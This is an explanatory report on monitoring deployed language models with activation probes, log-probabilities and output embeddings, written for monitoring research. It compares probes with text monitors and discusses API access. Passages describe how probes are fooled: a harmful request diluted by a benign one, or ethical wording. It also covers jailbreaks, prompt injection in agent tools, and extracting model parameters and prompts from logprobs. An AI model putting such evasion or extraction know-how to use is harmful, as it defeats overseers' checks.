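# Activations, log-probabilities and output embeddings as signals for monitoring deployed language models

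## What are activations, log-probabilities and output embeddings, and what are they monitored for?

Monitoring a deployed language model means checking its traffic during use for problems such as a user asking for help with a crime, an invented fact in an answer, an agent taking a step nobody asked for, or a provider swapping in a different model without telling users. The simplest way to check is to read the text, but a monitor can also use numerical signals. Activations are the vectors (lists of numbers) that the model computes internally for each token, or piece of text. Log-probabilities, or logprobs, are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each token in its answer. An output embedding is a single vector that a separate model computes from the finished text.

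### One answer, from prompt to text

Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers "Canberra." *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice, the model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. English tokens mostly match words, though Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in one 12-word German title. The question about Australia has about seven tokens, one for each of its six words and one for the question mark.

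The model first looks up each token in a table that has one row of numbers per vocabulary entry. That row is the token's starting vector. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe what happens next in terms of a residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Each layer makes two additions. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then works on the token's own vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts this in one line:

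hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + fₖ

Here hₖ is the token's vector after layer k, aₖ is the attention step's contribution and fₖ is the feed-forward step's. Each hₖ is an activation, or hidden state. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model with 80 layers, produces 560 of these vectors for a seven-token question. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on just one of its layers, layer 31. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations and returns a score for some property, such as how harmful a request is. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.

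What a probe can detect depends on the token position and layer of the vector it reads. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at the question mark can hold information about the whole question, while the vector at "What" holds nothing about Australia. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the residual stream mostly represents the current token in early layers and the next token in late layers, because the model is trained to predict the next token.

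After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by another table, the unembedding matrix, and gets one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Pretend the vocabulary has only three candidates, each a single token, with made-up logits:

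| Candidate | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.786 | −0.24 |
| Sydney | 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.175 | −1.74 |
| Melbourne | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.039 | −3.24 |

The middle column adds up to 69.5, and each probability is an entry divided by that total. The logprob is the natural logarithm of the probability. A logprob of 0 would mean the token is certain, and lower values mean it is less likely. Neighbouring logprobs in the table differ by 1.5, as the logits do, so converting logits to logprobs loses only the overall level of the scores.

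The serving software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. It draws "Canberra" about 79% of the time and "Sydney", which has a logprob of −1.74, about 18% of the time. Operators often adjust the probabilities by dividing every logit by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, "Canberra" would come up 95% of the time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines logprobs at a temperature of 1, so the temperature used for sampling does not change them. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model runs again to produce the full stop. If the full stop has a logprob of −0.01, the whole answer has a logprob of −0.25, the sum of the two tokens' logprobs, which is a probability of about 78%.

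### Two things called an embedding

The word "embedding" causes confusion because it has several meanings. The rows in the model's lookup table are called token embeddings. Jurafsky and Martin also call the vectors in higher layers "contextual embeddings", and they use "output embedding" for the last layer's vector, which is an internal state of the model. People who monitor deployed models usually mean something different by an embedding of the output.

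An output embedding here is a vector that a separate embedding model, usually a small one, produces for a whole text. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes how the embedding model cuts the text into its own tokens, runs them through its own layers to get one vector per token, and pools these into a single vector. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), which presents one such model, lists the usual ways to pool, which are to average all the token vectors, keep only the first or the last, or take a weighted average with learned weights. The resulting vector has the same number of entries whether the text was "Canberra." or a long essay. To compare two texts, software typically computes the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

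An output embedding is computed from the embedding model's activations, not the monitored model's. The monitored model affects the embedding only through the words it outputs, so "Canberra." gets the same embedding whether the monitored model gave it a probability of 0.79 or 0.20. The embedding also depends on what the embedding model learned to treat as similar. Baidya points out that a model trained to match paraphrases won't necessarily place a question near its correct answer, and any monitor built on such embeddings relies on that same notion of similarity.

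### When each signal exists

*A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) describes two phases of serving a request. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it adds one token per step. Activations for the whole prompt therefore exist before the user sees any of the reply, so a probe can score the request before then.

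Logprobs for the answer arrive one step at a time, starting with its first token. The logprob of "Canberra" is available when the software samples the word, because it is computed from the vector at the previous position. The activation for "Canberra" is available only one step later, when the model processes the word to predict what follows.

A monitor can compute an output embedding only after the model has written a passage. It can embed an answer paragraph by paragraph instead of waiting for the end, but one or two tokens give the embedding model very little information.

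Monitors that read text can check an answer while it is still being written, as Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) did in *When Do Model Internals Help?*. They can also inspect output held in a buffer before the user receives it or a tool executes it, as Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) note in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) says that probes can stop a harmful answer halfway whereas external guardrails must wait for the complete response, which is too strong as a general rule. The main difference is that a probe needs less extra computation, because it reuses numbers that the monitored model has already computed, while each check by a second language model requires another call to that model.

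### What the monitoring is for, and who does it

Monitoring for misuse means detecting when a user seeks harmful help from the model. In their work on cyberattacks, Alfano and colleagues want an alarm when a user makes a harmful request and again if the model starts to help, but not while it is refusing. This requires tracking the score throughout the conversation, because a single verdict on the whole conversation would not separate the refusal from the request.

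Factual errors are harder to see in the text, because the wrong answer "Sydney" reads as fluently as the correct answer "Canberra." Much of the research on detecting these errors looks for signs of model uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys this work.

Agent misbehaviour concerns models that act through tools, for example by running commands or sending email. The user may not be at fault, because a web page or message that the agent reads can contain planted instructions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) studies activation monitors for tool-using agents, and its settings include AgentDojo, a test suite with such planted instructions.

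The fourth task is to spot a change in the served model itself, rather than anything about a particular conversation. Chauvin and colleagues list reasons why an endpoint might start to behave differently while keeping the same name: the provider fine-tunes the model, compresses it to save money, edits the system prompt (the hidden instructions placed before every conversation) or moves to other hardware. This mostly worries customers, since a provider normally knows what it has deployed, but there are exceptions. Three times in 2025, a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the model built into the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

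Which of these signals someone can monitor depends on their access to the model. The provider runs the model and can read all of them, as can anyone who runs an open-weight model on machines they control. An API customer gets only what the provider sends, which always includes text and sometimes includes log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens. A customer of a hosted open-weight model can get the missing signals through replay, which means downloading the same weights and running a finished transcript through them.

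Researchers describe these positions with terms from security testing, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied to AI. For monitoring, white-box access means weights and activations, grey-box access means text plus partial information such as logprobs, and black-box access means text only. Papers use these terms differently, however. Casper and colleagues count some access to activations as grey-box. *Diff Mining* (2026), a method for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, treats next-token probabilities as grey-box, and so does the hallucination survey. But *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) classify these probabilities as white-box. A reader who relies on that label could rule out a method that needs only logprobs, which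 some API customers can get.

### The usual comparison

Text is the only thing all three parties have, so researchers usually compare signals that need less compute with a text monitor, a second language model that reads the conversation and judges it. McKenzie and colleagues built two versions. For the prompted version, they gave an off-the-shelf model the conversation and two possible continuations, one describing it as high-stakes and the other as low-stakes, and computed the score with a softmax over the continuations' log-likelihoods. For the fine-tuned version, they replaced the model's unembedding layer with a classifier and trained the whole model on labelled examples.

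A probe is a tiny classifier that runs on a large model's intermediate results, while a text monitor is an entire model that processes the text from scratch. The two differ in both input and classifier, so if one scores higher, we can't tell from the score alone which difference was responsible. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) separates these differences by classifying monitors first by what they read and then by how they turn it into a verdict.

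### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a monitor scores seven conversations. The three bad ones get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four good ones get 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With an alarm threshold of 0.6, the monitor flags two of the three bad conversations, so its true-positive rate (also called recall) is 67%. It also flags one of the four good ones, so its false-positive rate (FPR) is 25%. With a threshold of 0.85, it no longer flags the good conversation, but it also misses the bad one that scored 0.7, so its true-positive rate falls to 33%.

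AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one bad and one good conversation in which the bad one scores higher. Here that is 10 of 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC is useful for comparing monitors, but a deployed monitor has to run at a particular threshold, and most traffic is innocent. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations are bad, a monitor with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% raises 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones. For this reason, McKenzie and colleagues report the true-positive rate at 1% FPR alongside AUROC. A threshold chosen to give a 1% FPR on one set of examples may have a different FPR on another, so Guan and colleagues also report the FPR they measure on a second set.

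The numbers also depend on what counts as one case. Alfano and colleagues score chunks of a conversation, each a distinct request, action or explanation. In their tests on unfinished answers, Guan and colleagues count a safe response as a false positive if its score crosses the threshold at any point. This standard is demanding for a monitor that scores every token. If it averaged one false alarm per 1,000 tokens and its errors were independent, a safe response of 1,000 tokens would trigger it 63% of the time. Errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the real figure would probably be lower. In monitoring for changes to the served model, a case is a comparison between two batches of responses to the same prompt, and a false positive is an alarm when both batches came from the same model.

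## Which of these signals do proprietary APIs provide?

Customers of proprietary models get text and sometimes log-probabilities, but not activations. Log-probabilities have become harder to get from OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra does not return them under any setting. Many companies also sell embeddings as a separate service.

### OpenAI's rule for GPT-6

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists every field of a response from Chat Completions, one of the company's two main text interfaces (the newer one is the Responses API). Each answer includes the message, the reason the model stopped and, if the customer requests them, logprobs. A customer can request logprobs for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, although the API sometimes returns fewer. The response also includes token counts and, on request, moderation results. None of the listed fields contains activations.

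These logprobs cover only the tokens in the content of the model's message, so a customer can't submit a finished transcript and get logprobs for it. On a plain reading, they also exclude the arguments of tool calls, which are returned in a different field. This is a serious gap for monitoring agents, because an agent may write a harmless sentence such as "I'll tidy up the folder" and then issue a command that deletes the wrong files.

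For the GPT-6 family, logprobs depend on reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob parameters from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so developers cannot get logprobs from those two models. The 3 September entry announcing Astra in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms this for that model.

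Turning reasoning off to get logprobs changes the output the customer wanted to monitor. Terra reasons at medium effort by default, and without reasoning it may give a different and worse answer. The logprobs for that answer are a poor guide to what the model would have written after reasoning. This affects agents most, because an agent that reasons between tool calls needs an effort above "none" and therefore runs without logprobs. OpenAI directs developers to the Responses API for reasoning with tools.

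OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and the changelog entry does not mention logprobs. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a launch summary on a software directory, the API rejects requests that set Astra's reasoning effort to "none". If the GPT-6 rule still applies, GPT-6.2 Astra returns no logprobs. This is probably correct, but a directory site is weak evidence, and the summary does not show whether GPT-6.2 Sol returns them. The example response for GPT-6.2 Astra in the Chat Completions reference has an empty logprob field, as does a GPT-5 example in Microsoft's Azure documentation. These examples do not show whether logprobs are available, because the example requests did not ask for them.

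### What customers found with GPT-5

The GPT-6 rule is more consistent than the behavior customers encountered earlier in 2026. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that requests to GPT-5.2 had returned logprobs but then began to fail with a server error. Other users found that, with reasoning off, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per position. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned one, but gave server errors when the request asked for two or more. GPT-5.4 later accepted requests for 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The original GPT-5 models rejected requests for logprobs with a message that reasoning models do not support them.

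Some requests succeeded but returned no logprobs. This happened when users set the number of alternatives but left out a second parameter that tells the API to return logprobs. It also happened with structured outputs, a feature that forces the answer into a fixed data format. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another forum thread, a developer got logprobs for nine tokens of a plain answer from GPT-5.1 but none for a structured answer, although GPT-4.1 returned them for structured answers. The developer wanted a confidence score for classification labels, a task that suits a fixed format.

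OpenAI's GPT-6 guide lists no exception for structured outputs, but it is unconfirmed whether Terra, Sol and Luna actually return logprobs with them. A customer should test the exact production configuration, including the output format and the number of alternatives, and then keep counting responses that arrive without logprobs. Otherwise, a monitor that treats a missing value as a low risk score would stop working without anyone noticing.

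### Anthropic, Google, xAI and the hosts of open-weight models

Anthropic's API had no logprob setting in 2025, and whether it has one for the Claude Fable family is unconfirmed. Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, returned logprobs for Gemini models in 2025, but support for the Gemini 4 family is also unconfirmed. The best evidence for xAI comes from OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to more than 60 providers. Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025 that every xAI model available there returned logprobs. They also got logprobs from several OpenAI models, including the GPT-4.1 series, and from open-weight models in the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families.

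None of these companies is known to return activations through its chat API, so the table covers logprobs only. Each figure is the number of alternative tokens per position.

| Provider and models | Logprobs | Basis and date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | Probably none | TrustList, on the launch of 17 November 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Sol | Unconfirmed | OpenAI's changelog, 17 November 2026 |
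| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | None | OpenAI's changelog, 3 September 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Sol | None | OpenAI's GPT-6 guide, undated, 26 October 2026 or later |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20, with reasoning off | The same guide, and OpenAI's API reference, undated, 17 November 2026 or later |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | With reasoning off, with errors on some versions | Forum users' tests, early 2026 |
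| Anthropic: Claude Fable | Unconfirmed; no setting in 2025 | Anthropic's API as of 2025 |
| Google: Gemini 4 | Unconfirmed; earlier Gemini models returned them | Vertex AI as of 2025 |
| xAI | 8; current models unconfirmed | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| Azure and Fireworks | 5 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| Other hosts that return logprobs | 20 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |

Providers have also been withdrawing settings that text-based monitors rely on. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the model ignores temperature and the two other sampling settings that its predecessor accepted. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature either. Customers can still send the same prompt many times to see how much the answers vary, but they can't lower the temperature to make the answers more repeatable. OpenAI's newer models also reject the parameter that requests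 several answers at once, so each answer needs its own request.

OpenAI's Chat Completions reference now also marks the seed and system fingerprint fields as deprecated. The seed is a number that customers could fix to make sampling more repeatable. The system fingerprint is a code for the backend configuration that served the request, which OpenAI introduced so that customers could tell when the backend had changed.

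### How common is logprob support?

The table leaves out hundreds of smaller offerings. Chauvin and colleagues tested all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, where an endpoint is one model as served by one provider. They sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and requested one token, and 710 responded. Many of the failures were rate limits, especially on free models. When the researchers repeated the request with logprobs switched on, 164 endpoints returned them, which is 23% of the endpoints they could reach and 20% of those listed.

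The survey counted endpoints, so it is weak evidence of how much traffic has logprobs. An open-weight model with six hosts counts six times, however few people use it. In a separate part of the study, the team tracked the logprobs of 189 endpoints from ten providers. Seven companies that serve open-weight models accounted for 152 of them, and OpenAI, xAI and Azure for the other 37. Neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten.

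Providers can also restrict support for logprobs without removing it. On 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from the GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though its own API still accepted requests for a single token. Chauvin and colleagues could date the change to the hour because they were sending hourly requests. The minimum makes very short checks more expensive. It could also cause a repeat of the survey to miss models that do return logprobs, because a one-token request now produces an error.

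The survey predates GPT-6, and the share could have risen or fallen since. OpenAI has tightened its rules, but anyone can start hosting a new open-weight model with logprobs enabled.

### Why providers hold back logits

One reason is that complete logits give away part of the model. The model computes them by multiplying its last hidden vector by the unembedding matrix:

z = W h

Here h has d entries, where d is the model's hidden size, and W has one row for each token in the vocabulary. z is therefore always a weighted sum of the d columns of W. In Llama-3.3-70B, d is 8,192 and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each logit vector has about 128,000 entries. But all the logit vectors the model can produce lie in a subspace of at most 8,192 dimensions.

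For example, if the vocabulary had three tokens and the hidden vector had two entries, each logit vector would be a point in three-dimensional space, and all of these points would lie on one plane. Someone who collected enough of them could infer that the hidden size was 2. Logprobs retain nearly all of this information, because converting logits to logprobs subtracts the same number from every entry in a vector, which adds at most one dimension.

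Two 2024 papers inferred the hidden sizes of OpenAI models from API logprobs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues) recovered the hidden sizes of two small models, Ada (1,024) and Babbage (2,048), and extracted their unembedding matrices, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta) estimated a hidden size of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The APIs returned only a few logprobs at a time, but the researchers used other settings to collect enough of them to reconstruct the rest. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the first paper.

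The leak is limited, because the unembedding matrix holds only about 1.5% of the parameters in Llama-3.3-70B, and knowing it does not reveal the rest. A competitor might learn more from the hidden size, which is a clue to the model's total size and running cost.

Logprobs can also expose the prompt. Chauvin and colleagues cite *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which showed that hidden prompt text can be reconstructed from next-token probabilities. This matters to any company that sells a product built around a secret system prompt, even if it did not train the underlying model.

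The other main worry is that competitors will copy the model. Developers often train a new model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and probabilities are better training material than text. In the earlier example, the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.175. A competitor with logprobs can read that number from one response, but with text alone would have to ask the question about 1,400 times to estimate it with a standard error of one percentage point. Withholding logprobs makes distillation slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because distillation also works on plain text.

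These explanations fit the cap of 20 alternatives better than they fit OpenAI's rule about reasoning. Its GPT-6 guide doesn't explain why the API can return the top 20 logprobs with reasoning off but not with reasoning on.

### The case for returning them

Chauvin and colleagues argue that logprobs make APIs more transparent, and they hope customers will demand them. Their main evidence is logprob tracking, a method that uses the logprobs of a single output token to detect whether the served model has changed. A customer with logprobs can check some things about the service without trusting the provider.

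The argument for providing logprobs is strongest for open-weight models. Anyone can look up the hidden size of Llama-3.3-70B or download its unembedding matrix, so a company that hosts the model can't keep either secret by hiding logits. Hiding them doesn't prevent distillation either, because a competitor can run the model privately and record every logit. The remaining reasons to withhold logprobs are that they might expose hidden prompts and that they add some data to each response. Neither seems to justify refusing them to a customer who wrote the whole prompt.

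The trade-off is harder for proprietary models, and a short list of alternatives is a reasonable compromise. Five or 20 logprobs per position are enough for logprob tracking and for measuring how confident the model was in the word it chose. They reveal much less about the model's internals than a full vector would, as long as no other setting lets customers reconstruct the rest.

### What an embedding endpoint encodes

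The documentation menu on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* page lists embeddings under "specialized models", apart from text generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page marks the embeddings endpoint as unsupported, so a customer who wants an embedding of one of Astra's answers has to send the finished text to a different model.

An output embedding depends only on the text, so buying embeddings from the chat model's developer gives no extra insight into that model. A customer could just as well run a small open-weight encoder such as EmbeddingGemma on their own machine, which also avoids sending the text to a second company. Output embeddings are therefore the only one of the three signals that a provider can't withhold, as long as it returns text.

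### Scores and alarms that providers share

A provider could run a probe on its own model and give customers the score. The activations would stay private, and customers could choose their own thresholds. No major provider is known to do this.

OpenAI comes closest with its moderation scores. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), customers have been able since 4 June to request moderation results for the input and the output in the same response as the answer. The entry links the feature to omni-moderation-latest, a separate moderation model. Nothing in the entry suggests that the scores use the activations of the model that wrote the answer, so customers should treat them as the output of a text classifier.

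OpenAI also checks agents for misalignment on some Responses API requests to GPT-6 Astra. The checks run while the agent works and can trigger a safety alert or stop a conversation for review. The changelog does not specify whether they read text, activations or both. Customers get the alert but not a score behind it, so they can't adjust the threshold or estimate how many problems the checks miss.

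### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators sometimes get more access than customers do, but mostly to text. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning traces and answered a checklist of questions about the model. Reasoning traces help reveal when an agent is planning something it shouldn't, but they are text that the model wrote, so evaluators can't train a probe on them.

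Casper and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, also considered how a company could give auditors more access to its models without leaking the weights. Auditors could work on the company's premises, or send their analysis code to a secure interface that runs it on the model and returns only the results. Either arrangement would be enough to train and test a probe, but not to monitor a deployed model, because an audit covers a sample of behaviour over a few weeks and a monitor has to run on live traffic.

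The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps companies comply with the AI Act, covers some of this access in its chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to give independent evaluators free access to the strongest released version of a model, to its chains of thought, and to the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Models that are similarly safe to ones already assessed are exempt. An appendix on resources for evaluation teams also mentions activations and logits as access to provide where appropriate, which leaves the company a lot of discretion. The code has no provision for giving either signal to ordinary API customers.

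## How well do monitors that read a model's own activations work?

Probes catch most harmful requests and answers, but a text monitor trained for the same task is usually somewhat more accurate. The best evidence comes from two comparisons from autumn 2026. Text monitors did better on short chat answers, but a probe did better at finding the harmful steps in long agent sessions. The probe's better result probably has more to do with its training data than with any general advantage of activations over text.

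### How to build a probe

The developer first needs labelled conversations. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes messages and rate each from 1 to 10, then discarded the ambiguous ones rated 4 to 7. They also used a simple classifier based on word counts to remove messages whose label could be guessed from single words. Otherwise, a probe could have done well just by learning that "minor" and "trivial" mean low stakes.

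Next, the developer runs every conversation through the model and saves the activations at one layer. The developer has to find the best layer by experiment. When McKenzie and colleagues tested the layers of Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy rose until layer 30 and then slowly fell. They chose a layer adjacent to layer 30.

The last step is to fit the classifier. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, describe the standard version. It averages a conversation's activation vectors into one vector z and computes

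s = w·z + b, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Here w holds one weight for each entry of z, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the conversation is harmful. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of this loss over all the labelled conversations:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one. If the probe gives a harmful conversation a probability p = 0.9 of being harmful, the loss is 0.11, and if it gives p = 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Training the probe does not change the monitored model. An activation in Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 5,120 entries, so a linear probe on it learns only 5,121 numbers, one weight per entry plus a bias.

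A linear probe can't capture cases where two features are suspicious together but harmless separately. Oldfield and colleagues therefore add a term to the probe for every pair of activation entries, and optionally for triples and larger groups. They tested this on harmful and harmless prompts with four models. For some models and some categories of harmful prompt, accuracy was up to 10% higher than with a linear probe. Most monitoring research still starts with linear probes.

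### From token scores to an alarm

A probe can score every token, but an operator needs to know whether to raise an alarm about the conversation. Let hₜ be the activation for token t, T the number of tokens, and sₜ = w·hₜ + b the token's score. The simplest way to combine the scores is mean pooling:

S = (1/T) Σₜ sₜ

This gives the same result as scoring the averaged vector z. A rolling-window probe instead averages each run of W neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average:

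S = maxᵢ (1/W) (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + sᵢ₊W₋₁)

An attention probe learns which tokens matter. It has two weight vectors, q for how much attention a token gets and v for how harmful it looks:

S = Σₜ aₜ (v·hₜ) + b, aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

A recurrent probe keeps a running memory m and updates it at each token. One simple design is the minGRU, which Feng and colleagues proposed in *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024):

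mₜ = (1 − gₜ) mₜ₋₁ + gₜ cₜ, Sₜ = w·mₜ + b

The probe uses the current token's activation to compute the gate gₜ, which lies between 0 and 1, and the new content cₜ. A gate near 0 leaves the memory m as it was, and a gate near 1 replaces it with the new content. In practice, m is a vector, and each entry has its own gate.

Suppose a conversation contains a harmful passage of 20 tokens. Each of these tokens scores 4, every other token scores −2, and the alarm threshold is 0. The table shows the conversation's score at two lengths, assuming the attention probe gives a harmful token 150 times the weight of a harmless one and the recurrent probe's gate is 0.5 during the harmful passage.

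| Method | 1,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Rolling window of 16 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Attention | 2.5 | −1.2 |
| Recurrent, highest score | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Mean pooling misses the harmful passage in both the shorter and the longer conversation. Attention pooling detects it in the shorter one, but in the longer one 19,980 harmless tokens outweigh it. McKenzie and colleagues found a mild version of this problem when they tried to fool their attention probe. The probe's score fell when they put a request for instructions on harassing people after a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary.

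The rolling window avoids this kind of dilution, but it can still miss a harmful passage much shorter than the window, because it averages the passage with the harmless text around it. For example, four harmful tokens among twelve harmless ones score −0.5. The window also has more chances to raise a false alarm in a long conversation.

A recurrent probe can retain or discard information about a harmful passage, depending on what follows. If the model then refuses, the probe's gate can open and its score can fall, so the operator can let the refusal through. The probe has to learn this from examples, which is one reason it needs more training data.

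Large developers have moved away from plain averages over a whole conversation. According to Alfano and colleagues, Anthropic uses a linear probe with a rolling or exponentially weighted mean, Google applies attention within windows and takes the maximum, and OpenAI uses attention with a decay.

### The 2025 study of high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues set the pattern for later comparisons between probes and text monitors. They trained probes on their synthetic messages and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, tool use and posts about mental health. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, which was about as good as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters but worse than the largest ones.

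The gap was more noticeable at low false-positive rates. When each monitor flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best text monitor detected 55%. Neither is good enough to block users automatically.

Probes that used attention or mean pooling did well in this study, while a probe that read only the last token did poorly. This is consistent with the example above, because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, so averaging discards less information than it would for a harmful passage in a mostly harmless text.

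The probe also made mistakes that a human reader wouldn't. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but as low-stakes once the researchers deleted "emergency". Ethical language could also make it misclassify high-stakes prompts as low-stakes, as with one that advocated "responsible money laundering".

Labelled examples from the target setting helped the probes a lot. As few as 32 improved them, and with more examples they overtook a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The fine-tuned text monitors did not get the same extra examples, so it's unclear which kind of monitor benefits more.

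*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Anthropic, 2025) reports less promising results for linear probes. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, linear probes only matched a separate classifier 2% of the monitored model's size (1.4 billion parameters for a 70-billion-parameter model). Retraining the model's final layer as a detector worked much better, and beat separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

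### Short chat answers

In September 2026, Guan and colleagues compared four probes with two text monitors on answers from Qwen2.5-32B. They trained the probes on activations from layer 48, using 10,000 safe and 10,000 unsafe responses from a public dataset. One text monitor was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they fine-tuned on the same 20,000 responses. The other was Qwen3Guard-Stream, a 4-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had trained to detect unsafe text as it appears.

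For the test, the researchers used two jailbreaks to get harmful answers from Qwen2.5-32B. The test set had 346 harmful and 483 safe responses. They measured accuracy on complete responses and on unfinished ones, with a new score every 32 characters. The unfinished-response test used all the harmful responses but only 172 safe ones.

| Monitor | AUROC, full response | Recall at 5% target FPR | Actual FPR | Streaming recall | Streaming false alarms |
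|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 98.6% | 19.0% | 90.8% | 8.1% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 95.4% | 10.4% | 61.8% | 14.5% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 96.2% | 12.2% | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 96.8% | 14.5% | 82.4% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 98.3% | 6.2% | 57.5% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 96.8% | 5.6% | 94.8% | 5.8% |

On full responses, both text monitors beat every probe. Given one harmful and one safe response, the mean probe ranked them in the wrong order 1.8% of the time (AUROC 0.982), compared with 0.4% for Qwen3Guard (AUROC 0.996). Qwen3Guard's extra training data can't fully explain the gap, because the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B learned from the same examples as the probes and did almost as well as Qwen3Guard. The text monitors probably did better because fine-tuning adapts a whole language model to the task, whereas a linear probe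 has only a few thousand parameters to adjust.

The actual false-positive rates are a bigger concern for deploying a probe. Guan and colleagues set the thresholds using only 51 safe responses, so a 5% target allowed two false alarms. On the test set, the mean probe then flagged 19% of safe responses, or about 92 instead of the 24 expected at 5%. Its recall of 98.6% is the highest in the table largely because its threshold was so loose. A larger calibration set would have helped, but Qwen3Guard's threshold came from the same 51 responses and its false-positive rate was 5.6%. The probe's scores seem to have varied more than Qwen3Guard's between batches of safe responses.

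The rolling probe was the best of the four on unfinished responses. It detected about 316 of the 346 harmful ones and raised three false alarms, while Qwen3Guard detected about 328 and raised ten. These results don't show that the rolling probe is more precise, because a difference of seven false alarms could easily be due to chance, and a stricter threshold for Qwen3Guard would have reduced both its false alarms and its recall.

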